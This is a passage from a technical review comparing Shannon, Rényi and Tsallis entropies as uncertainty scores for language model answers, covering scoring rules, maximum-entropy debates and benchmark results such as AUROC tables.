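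Ferro and colleagues also describe a coding interpretation of Rényi entropy, as the lower limit on an exponential average of message length. This average penalizes long messages more heavily, which is useful when, for instance, they might overflow a buffer. Shannon entropy is the natural choice when each additional bit counts equally.

Interpreting Shannon entropy as code length gives it a unit, the bit, that is comparable across questions. Each additional bit doubles the effective number of answers. But a false answer can be as easy to compress as a true one, so this interpretation is not evidence that Shannon entropy detects errors better than Rényi or Tsallis entropy.

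### Building the uncertainty of an agent's session

The chain rule is especially attractive for AI agents, which may take dozens of steps before a task succeeds or fails. Oh and colleagues use it to define the total uncertainty of a session:

total = uncertainty of the initial request + sum over turns of (uncertainty of the agent's action + uncertainty of the reply).

The reply may come from a user or a software tool. The session also has a changing record of the conversation and database, but in this formulation the record adds no uncertainty because earlier events determine it.

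In an appendix, Oh and colleagues list Rényi and Tsallis entropies as alternatives that may be "worth investigating" because agents have long-range interactions and an evolving memory. They did not test either one.

Their experiment used simulated customer-service sessions from τ²-bench, a benchmark of shopping and telephone problems. GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 each attempted 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks once. The table gives the AUROC for the mean token entropy, the mean surprise of the chosen tokens, and the average confidence that the model stated in words.

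| Model and domain | Success rate | Token entropy | Token surprise | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.580 | 0.597 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.611 | 0.624 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.468 | 0.469 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.664 | 0.645 | 0.580 |

The best result for entropy, 0.664, is based on only four failed sessions. With so few, a useless score's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. In the other three rows, where successes and failures are roughly balanced, the standard deviation would be about 0.05. Oh and colleagues found a statistically significant rank correlation between entropy and failure only for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks.

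These results count against averaged Shannon entropy as a warning of failure in long sessions. They are not a test of the chain rule, because the score differs from the total in several ways:

- Oh and colleagues averaged the entropies over tokens and then over turns instead of adding them. A session of 40 turns at 0.1 each has a lower average than one of 10 turns at 0.2 each, but its total is twice as high.
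- They calculated each entropy from the five most likely tokens only.
- They set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero. The sessions were therefore not random draws from the distributions whose entropy they measured.
- They left out the uncertainty of the replies. In a separate test, they used the agent's model to score the customer's messages, and the results differed markedly from those of the model that had written the messages.

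An accurate total of the uncertainty might not have done better. Oh and colleagues argue that simple aggregation treats every action alike, although a clarifying question can reduce later uncertainty. In the telecom tasks, average uncertainty even fell more sharply late in the failed sessions than in the successful ones.

The experiment is not evidence for Tsallis entropy over Shannon entropy, because it never compared the two on the same sessions. The surprise of the chosen tokens, which involves no entropy formula, performed almost the same as entropy in all four rows. This suggests that the problem is at least partly in the token probabilities or the averaging, neither of which a new entropy formula would change.

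### The dispute over maximum entropy

Another defence of Shannon entropy comes from the theory of inference. Under the principle of maximum entropy, one chooses the probability distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit the known facts. Shore and Johnson (1980) asked which entropy makes this method consistent. They required the result to be unique and not to depend on how the outcomes are labelled. It also had to be the same whether one treats separate subsets of outcomes, or independent systems, one at a time or together. They concluded that only Shannon entropy, or a function with the same maximum, meets these requirements.

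*Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data* (Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013) uses this result against Tsallis entropy, showing that maximizing it can produce correlations for which there is no evidence.

For example, suppose a forecaster knows only that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7 in each of two cities. Maximizing Shannon entropy gives a joint distribution in which rain in one city is independent of rain in the other, while maximizing Tsallis entropy at q = 2 gives one in which they are dependent.

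| | Shannon | Tsallis, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain in both cities | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Rain in the first only | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Rain in the second only | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Rain in neither | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Under the Tsallis solution, rain in the first city lowers the chance of rain in the second to 64%, while a dry day in the first raises it to 83%. Rényi entropy of order 2 gives the same solution because it ranks distributions the same way. Rényi entropy is additive, so additivity is not enough to avoid the problem. Pressé and colleagues argue that correlations should come from the data or from a prior distribution that represents earlier knowledge.

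Tsallis (2015), in *Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms for Wide Classes*, replied that the axioms suit systems whose number of possible states grows exponentially with their size. In strongly correlated systems, that number may grow much more slowly. Suppose a system of N elements has N² equally likely states. When N doubles from 100 to 200, its Shannon entropy, 2 ln N, rises only from 9.2 to 10.6, while its Tsallis entropy at q = 1/2, 2(N − 1), rises from 198 to 398, nearly in proportion to N. Tsallis considers entropy's proportionality to system size a requirement of thermodynamics.

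Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues answered in *Reply to C. Tsallis' Comment* (2015) that the Shore–Johnson method can handle interactions of any strength. Physicists already use Shannon entropy to model magnets whose atoms influence one another, with the correlations supplied as data. Pressé and colleagues argue that whether entropy grows in proportion to a system's size is a result of the inference and should not determine the formula in advance.

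Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, found a gap in Shore and Johnson's original proof. The proof assumes that if the known facts about two systems are separate, the inferred distribution must make the systems independent, but the written axioms do not include this requirement. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) describes it as a hidden assumption that Shore and Johnson made inadvertently. Without it, the axioms allow a family of entropies that includes Rényi and Tsallis entropies at every positive order. Jizba and Korbel also give the example of the momenta of particles produced in proton collisions, where distributions from this family fit best at orders between 1.05 and 1.10.

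Jizba and Korbel are right that the axioms as written do not single out Shannon entropy. But the objection illustrated by the two cities still applies. Not knowing whether a correlation exists is different from knowing that there is none, but it still gives no reason to assume a negative correlation whose strength depends on q. Choosing an order other than Shannon's requires some justification from the system itself, as in the particle collisions.

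### When the model supplies the distribution

Little of this dispute is relevant to scoring language model outputs. Maximum entropy is used to infer an unknown distribution, whereas a language model has already produced one. The model's conditional probabilities include whatever dependence between tokens it has learned. Calculating a Tsallis entropy from them does not change them or introduce a false correlation, so the objection of Pressé and colleagues does not apply. Jizba and Korbel's result also does not show that an entropy of another order would identify false answers better.

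Both sides distinguish using entropy to choose a distribution from using it to count that distribution's typical outcomes. Pressé and colleagues ask in their 2013 article whether anyone needs a maximum-entropy principle once the full distribution is known. Ferro and colleagues, who recommend generalized entropies for some inference problems, call these uses "distinct roles" of entropy.

The dispute does matter when part of the distribution is missing. An operator may have a probability for each claim in an answer but no estimate of how the claims depend on one another. Estimating the joint distribution by maximizing entropy would raise the two-city problem again, because a Tsallis or Rényi entropy of order 2 would introduce a correlation that nobody had observed.

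## The case for an entropy with an adjustable order

Shannon entropy weights each outcome's surprise by its probability, and users cannot adjust it to make rare outcomes count for more or less. da Costa and Modenesi call the framework built on Shannon entropy "rigid" rather than wrong. They treat the order q as a way to control this weight. This matters for language models because their vocabularies often contain 100,000 tokens or more, nearly all of them very unlikely at any given position.

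### A long tail in one token's distribution

Suppose a model gives its most likely next token a probability of 0.9. The remaining 0.1 could all go to one other token, or it could be spread evenly over 100,000 tokens, giving each a probability of one in a million. The table compares both cases with a fair coin.

| Entropy | 0.9 and one rival | 0.9 and 100,000 rivals | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
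| Shannon | 0.325 | 1.476 | 0.693 |
| Tsallis, q = 2 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Rényi, q = 2 | 0.198 | 0.211 | 0.693 |
| Tsallis, q = 1/2 | 0.53 | about 200 | 0.828 |
| Rényi, q = 1/2 | 0.47 | 9.23 | 0.693 |

The single rival adds 0.230 to the Shannon entropy, while the 100,000 rivals together add 0.1 × 13.816 = 1.382, because each of them would be much more surprising. At q = 2, the formula squares the probabilities, so the 100,000 rivals add only 0.0000001 to the sum. At q = 1/2, it takes their square roots, which are 0.001 each and add up to 100.

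The order therefore affects which tokens look uncertain. By Shannon entropy, the token with the long tail is about twice as uncertain as a fair coin. At q = 2, it is much less uncertain than the coin under both Rényi and Tsallis entropy. The ranking reverses at an order of about 1.16, so even a small increase above Shannon's order of 1 can change the ranking when the tail is this long.

The tail has little effect at q = 2 because the most likely token almost determines the score. Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, prove that for any order q above 1, the Rényi entropy lies between

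−ln p_max and q / (q − 1) × (−ln p_max),

where p_max is the probability of the most likely token. The upper limit holds because the sum of p^q cannot be smaller than p_max^q. With p_max = 0.9 and q = 2, the entropy must lie between 0.105 and 0.211, however the model divides the remaining 10%. Shannon entropy has no such limit and keeps growing with the number of rivals.

### Noise or warning

Supporters of orders above 1 regard the tail of low-probability tokens as noise. *Beyond Entropy* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that Shannon entropy is poorly suited to large, heavy-tailed vocabularies and that Rényi entropy of order 2 is "less sensitive to low-probability noise". A standard language model gives every token some probability, including tokens that would make no sense in context, and the number of such tokens has little to do with whether the answer is true.

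Text-generation software often discards the tail of unlikely tokens. *p-less Sampling* (2025) sets the cut-off at the collision probability, the sum Σ p^q at q = 2. This is 0.82 for the distribution with a single rival and 0.81 for the one with a long tail, so only the preferred token is kept in both. Uncertainty among tokens the software can never choose has no effect on the answer.

In other cases, the tail is a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. Suppose a user asks for the surname of an obscure chemist. A model that has learned the name may split its probability between that name and a similar one, while a model that is guessing may give a common surname the highest probability and spread the rest over thousands of others. An entropy of order 2 would barely reflect that spread. Harmless synonyms can also explain a single alternative, but not 100,000 of them.

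### A test of the order on finished answers

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested which orders of Rényi entropy detect wrong answers best. They used a sampling method that extends 32 partial answers to a problem at once, one token at a time, and from time to time copies the more promising ones and drops others. At each position, they calculated the Rényi entropy of the next-token distribution for every partial answer and combined the results with an exponential average. They added these averages over all positions to get one score per problem.

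The partial answers come from a sharpened version of the model's distribution, which favours likely answers. The total is therefore an uncertainty score built from Rényi entropies, not the exact Rényi entropy of the whole answer.

The table gives the AUROC for 500 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH500 (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems). The last column uses only the log probability of the answer the system returned.

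| Benchmark and model | q = 1/2 | q = 1 (Shannon) | q = 4 | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.836 | 0.825 | 0.816 | 0.810 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.850 | 0.821 | 0.806 | 0.805 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.834 | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.801 |
| MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.884 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.744 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.782 | 0.779 | 0.753 | 0.741 |
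| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.658 | 0.686 | 0.642 | 0.635 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.743 | 0.733 | 0.724 | 0.719 |

Order 1/2 beats Shannon entropy in seven of the eight rows, but the average gain over all eight is only about 0.009. Order 4 never beats Shannon entropy. It performs much like the log probability, as expected of a score that depends mainly on the most likely token. These results are evidence against treating the probabilities of the other tokens as noise, at least for mathematics.

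The far end of the tail seems to be noise. At q = 1/4, the score was nearly proportional to the answer's length, and the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 fell from 0.834 to 0.743. Order 1/2 still outperformed the log probability when Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used only the 100, or even the 10, most likely tokens at each position. The useful information is therefore mostly in how the model divides probability among a few plausible tokens.

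In the 100,000-rival example, keeping only the top 100 tokens and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 lowers the Rényi entropy at q = 1/2 from 9.23 to 0.20. This is below the 0.47 for the single rival, so cutting off the tail reverses the ranking of the two cases. An operator who uses a low order also has to decide where to cut off the vocabulary.

Order 1/2 also has an interpretation in terms of search effort. Suppose a target token has probability p_i of being token i, and a program draws tokens independently until it hits the target. If it draws token i with probability r_i, it needs 1 / r_i draws on average to hit that token. The expected number of draws is therefore the sum of p_i / r_i over all tokens. The best strategy is to make r_i proportional to the square root of p_i, which gives

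expected draws = (Σ √p)² = e^(Rényi entropy of order 1/2).

This is 1.6 draws for the single rival and about 10,200 for the 100,000 rivals. The score sums the logarithms of such search efforts over the answer. Search effort gives order 1/2 a concrete meaning, as code length does for Shannon entropy, but neither measures whether an answer is true.

In this experiment, the order mattered less than the pooling method. Dividing the summed Shannon entropy by the number of tokens lowered the AUROC on MATH500 by 0.11 to 0.48. The largest difference between orders 1/2 and 1 in the table is 0.029.

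### The order as a setting to be learned

Da Costa and Modenesi argue more broadly that researchers in several areas of machine learning have independently replaced formulas based on Shannon entropy with versions that have an adjustable order q. In each case, setting q = 1 restores the original method. They conclude that q should be learned from data instead of fixed in advance.

Their clearest example is attention, which sets how much each earlier token in a language model influences the next one. The usual formula, softmax, turns scores into weights by maximizing the average score plus the Shannon entropy of the weights, and it gives every option a positive weight. Replacing Shannon entropy with Tsallis entropy of an order above 1 gives low-scoring options a weight of exactly zero. In an example with seven options, an order of 2 leaves only two with a positive weight. Some models learn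 a separate order for each attention unit, and the learned values range from about 1 to well above it.

Da Costa and Modenesi also argue that an adjustable method cannot do worse than the standard one if q is "chosen or learned well", because q = 1 is always available. That condition matters because a badly chosen order can do worse than Shannon entropy.

They also claim that the non-additive term in the Tsallis entropy of two parts, (1 − q)S(A)S(B), is "a coarse model of correlation" between the parts, which Shannon entropy cannot express. Their discussion of uncertainty measures is brief and includes no test on finished answers.

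### Rényi and Tsallis entropies inside training and routing

Several recent methods use these entropies to train models or to direct their internal computation. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to solve reasoning problems. At each training step, they updated the model on only the 10% of tokens whose next-token distributions differed most from the average across several attempts at the same problem. In their theoretical analysis, they use Rényi entropy of order 2 to explain why this keeps the model from becoming too repetitive or too random.

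The selection uses a different quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is built from Shannon-type logarithms. Feng and colleagues compared it with two other measures of difference and with random selection, and they also varied the share of tokens selected. They measured the share of problems solved in one attempt or in four. None of these comparisons replaces Shannon entropy with Rényi entropy, so the results cannot show which entropy is better.

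*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) derives a training signal that directly includes Rényi entropy, an additive entropy with an adjustable order. At the start of training, the penalty for each token is (q − 1) times the Rényi entropy of the distribution the model drew it from. These penalties add up over the rest of the answer, so training favours tokens that lead to less uncertain continuations.

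Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Tsallis entropy for routing in *DYNMOLE*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B with six small add-on networks, called experts, and a router that gives each expert a probability for every token. If the Tsallis entropy of these probabilities exceeds a threshold, the model uses all six experts. Otherwise it uses only the most likely ones. A training penalty also pushes the router towards low entropy.

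Their model averaged 77.6% accuracy on nine benchmarks, most of them tests of commonsense reasoning. A competing method, MoLA, averaged 75.3%, and their model without the entropy penalty averaged 75.8%. Of the orders tested, from q = 1.0 (Shannon entropy) to q = 1.4, q = 1.1 gave the best accuracy.

This comparison varies the order, but it may also change the effect of the threshold and the penalty. Six equally likely experts have an entropy of 1.79 at q = 1 and 1.28 at q = 1.4. If the threshold and the weight of the penalty stay the same, a higher order sends fewer tokens to all six experts and weakens the penalty. A Shannon version with a retuned threshold and penalty might have done as well. Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of the model's answers, but neither they nor Feng and colleagues tested whether an entropy score can identify which finished answers are wrong.

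### A different order and non-additivity are separate claims

Arguments for Tsallis entropy often claim both that some order other than 1 works better than order 1, which is Shannon entropy, and that non-additivity is itself useful. Rényi entropy has the same adjustable order but is additive, so evidence for the first claim does not support the second.

Li and colleagues, for example, cite non-additivity as an advantage of Tsallis entropy over Shannon entropy, but their three arguments are all about the order, q. First, an adjustable q gives flexibility. Second, the slope of Shannon entropy becomes infinite as an expert's probability approaches zero, which can destabilize training, whereas the slope of Tsallis entropy stays finite for orders above 1. Third, a higher order gives more weight to the likely experts. Rényi entropy has all three properties too.

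The table sorts the main reasons by the property on which they depend.

| Reason | Given by | Property needed | Does Rényi entropy have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely tokens are noise | Feng and colleagues | order above 1 | yes |
| Plausible rivals help to reveal errors | Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues | order below 1 | yes |
| Rare outcomes do not destabilize training | Li and colleagues | order above 1 | yes |
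| Attention can ignore irrelevant tokens | da Costa and Modenesi | order above 1 | yes |
| The entropy is concave and has a simple slope | da Costa and Modenesi | Tsallis formula | not in general above 1 |
| Correlation between parts needs an extra term | da Costa and Modenesi | non-additivity | no |

Only the last reason is about non-additivity. The one before it does favour Tsallis over Rényi entropy, but because of concavity.

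Testing non-additivity itself would require an experiment that switches only between Rényi and Tsallis entropy, at the same order. None of these experiments makes that comparison. The test would also need a step where the two can give different results. In the routing method of Li and colleagues, the decision to use all six experts depends on a single distribution, so Rényi entropy with a converted threshold would send exactly the same tokens to all six. The training penalty could behave differently because it averages the entropies of many tokens.

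### Can the order be fitted to a benchmark?

An adjustable order gives researchers another way to make a method look good. If they try many orders on a benchmark and report the best, part of that order's advantage may be due to chance. Shannon entropy avoids this risk because its order is fixed.

Li and colleagues' experiment is open to this objection. They compared values of q on ARC, OpenBookQA, BoolQ and PIQA, which are also among the benchmarks in their main results. They list only training and test sets for these benchmarks, so the test questions may have influenced their choice of q = 1.1.

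The usual reply is to choose the order q on held-out data, which is used neither for training nor for the final test. Da Costa and Modenesi recommend this because learning q along with the rest of the model often fails. Training can lower the loss by moving q to a value at which the entropy term no longer constrains the model.

They illustrate the remedy by training a small network on three classes after deliberately corrupting some of the training labels. They chose q using a small set of correctly labelled examples. Here q belongs to the loss function, where values below 1 limit the penalty for confident errors, so the learned values are not evidence about the best order for an uncertainty score.

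| Corrupted labels | Accuracy at q = 1 | Accuracy with learned q | Learned q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.1% | 86.3% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 68.5% | 76.6% | 0.17 |
| 40% | 53.2% | 64.8% | 0.08 |

Learning q improved accuracy considerably when the labels were corrupted. Accuracy hardly changed with clean labels, but the procedure still chose a value far from 1. Da Costa and Modenesi explain that performance was almost the same across a wide range of q, so the chosen value was close to arbitrary. A learned order other than 1 is therefore not in itself evidence that Shannon entropy is wrong for the data.

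They also warn against learning the order and the temperature together, because both control how peaked a distribution is. An operator who tunes both on the same answers may find many combinations that work about equally well.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues applied the held-out test to uncertainty scores. For each of their eight combinations of model and benchmark, they chose the order with the best average AUROC on the other seven, which was 1/2 every time. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on a single model or benchmark. However, for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, order 1/2 gave an AUROC of 0.658, while Shannon entropy would have given 0.686. All eight combinations also involve mathematics, so we cannot tell from them which order would suit biographies or legal questions.

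An operator with a new task would need a fairly large set of labelled answers to choose between nearby orders. With 500 answers, a quarter of them wrong, an AUROC of about 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The difference in AUROC between two orders has a smaller standard error because both are computed on the same answers, but the average gain from order 1/2 was only 0.009.

In some applications the order makes no practical difference. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, used entropy to track how a model's next-token prediction changes from layer to layer. They got equivalent results across a range of orders that included Shannon's, so they kept Shannon entropy as a default that needs no tuning. However, they were distinguishing between model families and task types, and did not test whether the order matters for detecting errors.

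Another option is to report several orders at once, as ecologists have long done when measuring species diversity. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a reason to do so for language models. Srivastava trained GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds and compared the word frequencies in its texts before and after. In samples of 13,000 words, the number of different words fell by 24%, which lowered the entropy of order 0. But the entropy of order 2 rose by 0.91 bits (0.63 nats), because the most common words had become less dominant.

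Whether diversity had gone up or down therefore depended on the order. No single order reliably indicated when a model had become worse at predicting real text, so Srivastava recommends reporting a range of orders alongside a separate measure of quality. A range is harder to use for flagging answers, because a threshold applies to a single number. An operator would have to combine the entropies into one score, and learning the weights would again require labelled answers.

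## The case for letting the loss choose the entropy, and why concavity matters

Tuning the order requires labelled answers, and the best value may change between tasks. Supporters of the third position instead start from a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake, and derive the entropy from it. On this view, the uncertainty in a distribution is the lowest expected loss that someone who knows the distribution can achieve.

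Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, state this as a general definition. A person chooses an action before learning the outcome, then suffers a loss that depends on both. If p is the distribution of the outcomes, then

entropy of p = the smallest expected loss that any action can achieve under p.

Every decision problem therefore has its own entropy. For example, if the task is to guess a number and the loss is squared error, the best guess is the mean and the entropy is the variance.

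In forecasting, the action is a reported list of probabilities, r, which need not equal p. A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is smallest when the forecaster reports r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the score as a reward to maximize, which only reverses the sign.

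Some natural-looking losses are not proper, such as one minus the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), reporting them honestly gives an expected loss of 0.46, but falsely claiming certainty about the first outcome gives only 0.3. Gneiting and Raftery reject the equivalent reward because it encourages forecasters to exaggerate the probabilities of the most likely outcomes.

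### Three losses and their entropies

**Log loss** is −ln r(x), where r(x) is the reported probability of the actual outcome x. Its expected value is −Σ p ln r, which exceeds −Σ p ln p by Σ p ln(p/r). This excess is never negative. Because ln t is at most t − 1,

Σ p ln(r/p) ≤ Σ p (r/p − 1) ≤ 0,

and the excess is minus the left-hand side. Honest reporting is therefore best, and the smallest expected loss is Shannon entropy.

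**Brier loss** adds up the squared differences between the reported probabilities and what happened, counting the actual outcome as 1 and every other outcome as 0. Its expected value is

1 − 2 Σ p r + Σ r² = 1 − Σ p² + Σ (r − p)².

The last term is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the smallest expected loss is 1 − Σ p², the Tsallis entropy of order 2.

**Zero–one loss** applies when someone names a single outcome and loses 1 if it is wrong. Naming outcome a has an expected loss of 1 − p(a), so the best choice is the most likely outcome. The entropy is then 1 − p_max, where p_max is that outcome's probability. The min-entropy, −ln p_max, increases with this entropy, so the two rank distributions identically.

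| Loss | Entropy | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Shannon | 0.802 | 0.693 |
| Brier | Tsallis, q = 2 | 0.460 | 0.5 |
| Zero–one | 1 − p_max | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The loss affects which distribution counts as more uncertain. If only a correct guess matters, the coin is more uncertain, because the best guess fails half the time instead of 30% of the time. Under log loss, the unlikely third outcome adds enough expected loss to reverse the order.

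### The losses behind other orders

Grünwald and Dawid also give a recipe that turns suitable convex functions into proper scoring rules. Applied to the Tsallis formula, it gives a family called power scores:

loss = (1 − q × r(x)^(q − 1)) / (q − 1) + Σ r^q.

This is the Brier loss at q = 2, and it becomes log loss as q approaches 1. Averaging it over the outcomes with r = p gives the Tsallis entropy of order q. Every Tsallis entropy of positive order therefore comes from a proper loss, and the order determines how heavily the loss penalizes a confident mistake. The table compares a 50/50 forecast with one that gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.0001.

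| Order | Loss after a 50/50 forecast | Loss after the confident mistake | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.828 | 99.0 | 120 |
| 1 (log loss) | 0.693 | 9.21 | 13 |
| 2 (Brier loss) | 0.5 | 2.00 | 4 |

The loss can grow without limit only at order 1 and below, so someone who finds one confident mistake much worse than several hesitant ones has a reason to choose a low order.

One can also start from a concave entropy and derive a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of this result, which is due to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1971. For a claim that is either true or false, one plots the entropy against the probability of "true" and draws the tangent at the reported probability. The tangent's height at probability 1 is the loss if the claim turns out true, and its height at probability 0 is the loss if it turns out false. For the Tsallis entropy of order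 2, which is 2p(1 − p), the tangent at 0.9 has a height of 0.02 at probability 1 and 1.62 at probability 0, which are the Brier losses for a forecast of 0.9.

Because Rényi entropies of positive order up to 1 are concave, the same construction gives a loss for each of them. For each order above 1, some decision problem still ranks distributions as the Rényi entropy does, though it doesn't reproduce the entropy's values. Suppose someone divides one unit of money among the outcomes and receives the square root of the amount placed on the one that occurs. The best division is proportional to p², and its expected reward is √(Σ p²), which is higher when the Rényi entropy of order 2 is lower. Gneiting and Raftery's spherical score has the same expected reward, and their pseudospherical scores give the Rényi rankings for other orders above 1.

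### Does matching the loss help?

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, consider a system that may decline to answer some questions. It should decline the questions with the highest expected loss, because this minimizes the average loss on the rest. The uncertainty score should therefore come from the loss used to judge the answers.

They tested this with a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on a standard dataset of forest types. The matching entropy worked best for each of the three losses, most clearly for zero–one loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the three entropies gave similar results because the classifier usually gave substantial probability to only a few classes. With two classes, the three entropies always produce the same ranking.

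Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, applied zero–one loss to whole answers. The resulting uncertainty is one minus the probability of the model's most likely answer, but they use the negative logarithm of that probability instead. Finding the most likely answer would require searching an enormous number of token sequences, so they take the greedy answer and sum the negative log-probabilities of its tokens. They call this score greedy negative log-likelihood (G-NLL).

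Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer. If a model gives "The" probability 0.6 as the first word, followed by three equally likely continuations, each of those complete answers has probability 0.2. A one-word answer with probability 0.4 is more likely, but greedy decoding does not produce it. G-NLL is therefore 1.609 (−ln 0.2), while the min-entropy is 0.916 (−ln 0.4).

Aichberger and colleagues compared G-NLL with entropy scores that used ten sampled answers each. They tested four versions of Llama-3.1 and two of Falcon Mamba on trivia questions, simple arithmetic problems and questions from Google searches. Each model answered once in short phrases and once in full sentences. The researchers judged short answers in two ways, by word overlap with the reference answer and by asking a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whether they were correct. For full sentences, they used only the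 Llama model. The table gives the AUROC averaged over models, datasets and ways of judging correctness.

| Score | Short phrases | Full sentences | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy over answers | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy, using answer probabilities | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy, counting samples only | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| G-NLL | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The two best scores averaged 0.721 and 0.707 overall. G-NLL came first in 13 of 18 comparisons, but its lead over the best sampling method was statistically significant in only five. Generating a single greedy answer also takes far less compute than generating ten samples.

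The result supports G-NLL as a practical tool more strongly than it supports zero–one loss, because the comparison changes both the loss and the difficulty of estimating the score. Aichberger and colleagues show the difference in difficulty with artificial distributions over four-token answers, which are small enough to calculate the true values. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true min-entropy, while estimates of Shannon entropy varied widely even with several samples.

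Their theoretical bounds also suggest that min-entropy takes fewer samples to estimate than Shannon entropy. Suppose we want an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, and the answers within 0.1 of the highest log probability together have a 30% chance of being sampled. Then ten samples are enough to estimate the min-entropy. If the log probabilities span a range of 20, the same guarantee for Shannon entropy requires about 74,000 samples. This is a worst-case bound, so far fewer may be enough in practice, but ten samples could easily leave a large error. Shannon entropy may therefore have performed worse because it was poorly estimated, rather than because log loss was the wrong choice.

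### Correct answers and exact strings

Zero–one loss on whole answers treats every token sequence as a separate outcome. In the Canada example, "Ottawa" has probability 0.5, so the uncertainty is 0.5. This loss counts "It is Ottawa" as a mistake. Grouping the answers by meaning gives Ottawa a probability of 0.74 and lowers the uncertainty to 0.26.

This difference can change which answers a system flags. Suppose another question has only two possible answers, with different meanings and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Its uncertainty is 0.3 whether we compare strings or meanings. The Canada question is more uncertain than this one when we compare strings but less uncertain when we compare meanings, even though the loss is zero–one in both cases. We therefore have to decide what counts as the same answer as well as choose a loss.

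Longer answers make the problem worse because they can be worded in more ways. When the answers were full sentences, G-NLL performed best for three of the six models and worse than semantic entropy for the other three. Aichberger and colleagues describe a version that uses the probability of the most likely meaning group, but they leave testing it to future work. It would require several samples, so it would lose G-NLL's computational advantage.

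The mathematics experiments by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues are also evidence against simply choosing the entropy that matches the loss. They used a zero–one criterion, judging each answer as right or wrong. If the model's probability for an answer were its true chance of being right, no other score using the same information could have a higher AUROC. Yet their score built from Rényi entropies of order 1/2 beat the answer's log probability in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. The probability of a string is evidently not the probability that it is correct, and the uncertainty about other tokens helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

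A related problem is that the smallest expected loss is calculated as if the model's distribution were right. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.9, but such claims are true only 60% of the time. The Brier entropy of the model's forecast is 0.18, while its actual expected loss is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 1.62 = 0.66. Kang and colleagues describe how to split such a loss into a part that even a perfect forecaster would suffer, here 0.48, and an excess, here 0.18, due to the model's error, which changing the loss does not remove.

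### When nobody has stated the loss

Few users could write down a loss function. An operator may know that a false medical claim is worse than a missing one, but not how many times worse. One response is to average over the possible loss functions.

Suppose an operator must show or withhold a claim that is true with probability p. The loss is c for showing a false claim and 1 − c for withholding a true one, where c is between 0 and 1. The expected loss is then (1 − p)c if the operator shows the claim and p(1 − c) if the operator withholds it. Showing it is better when p is above c, and the smaller expected loss is the entropy for that value of c.

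If every value of c is equally plausible, the average of these entropies is

p²(1 − p)/2 + p(1 − p)²/2 = p(1 − p)/2,

a quarter of the Tsallis entropy of order 2. If we instead weight each c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which emphasizes cases where one mistake is much worse than the other, the total is exactly the Shannon entropy. Gneiting and Raftery give these two weightings for the Brier and log losses. Shannon entropy is thus a reasonable choice for someone who expects very unequal costs but does not know which mistake will be the expensive one.

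An operator who does know c has little use for either entropy, because deciding whether to withhold a claim only requires comparing its probability p with c. The entropy measures the expected loss that remains after the best decision. At c = 0.9, a claim with a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of only 0.05, because withholding it is clearly right and leads to a loss of only 0.1 if the claim is true. A claim with a probability of 0.9 has a higher entropy, 0.09, because it lies exactly on the decision boundary.

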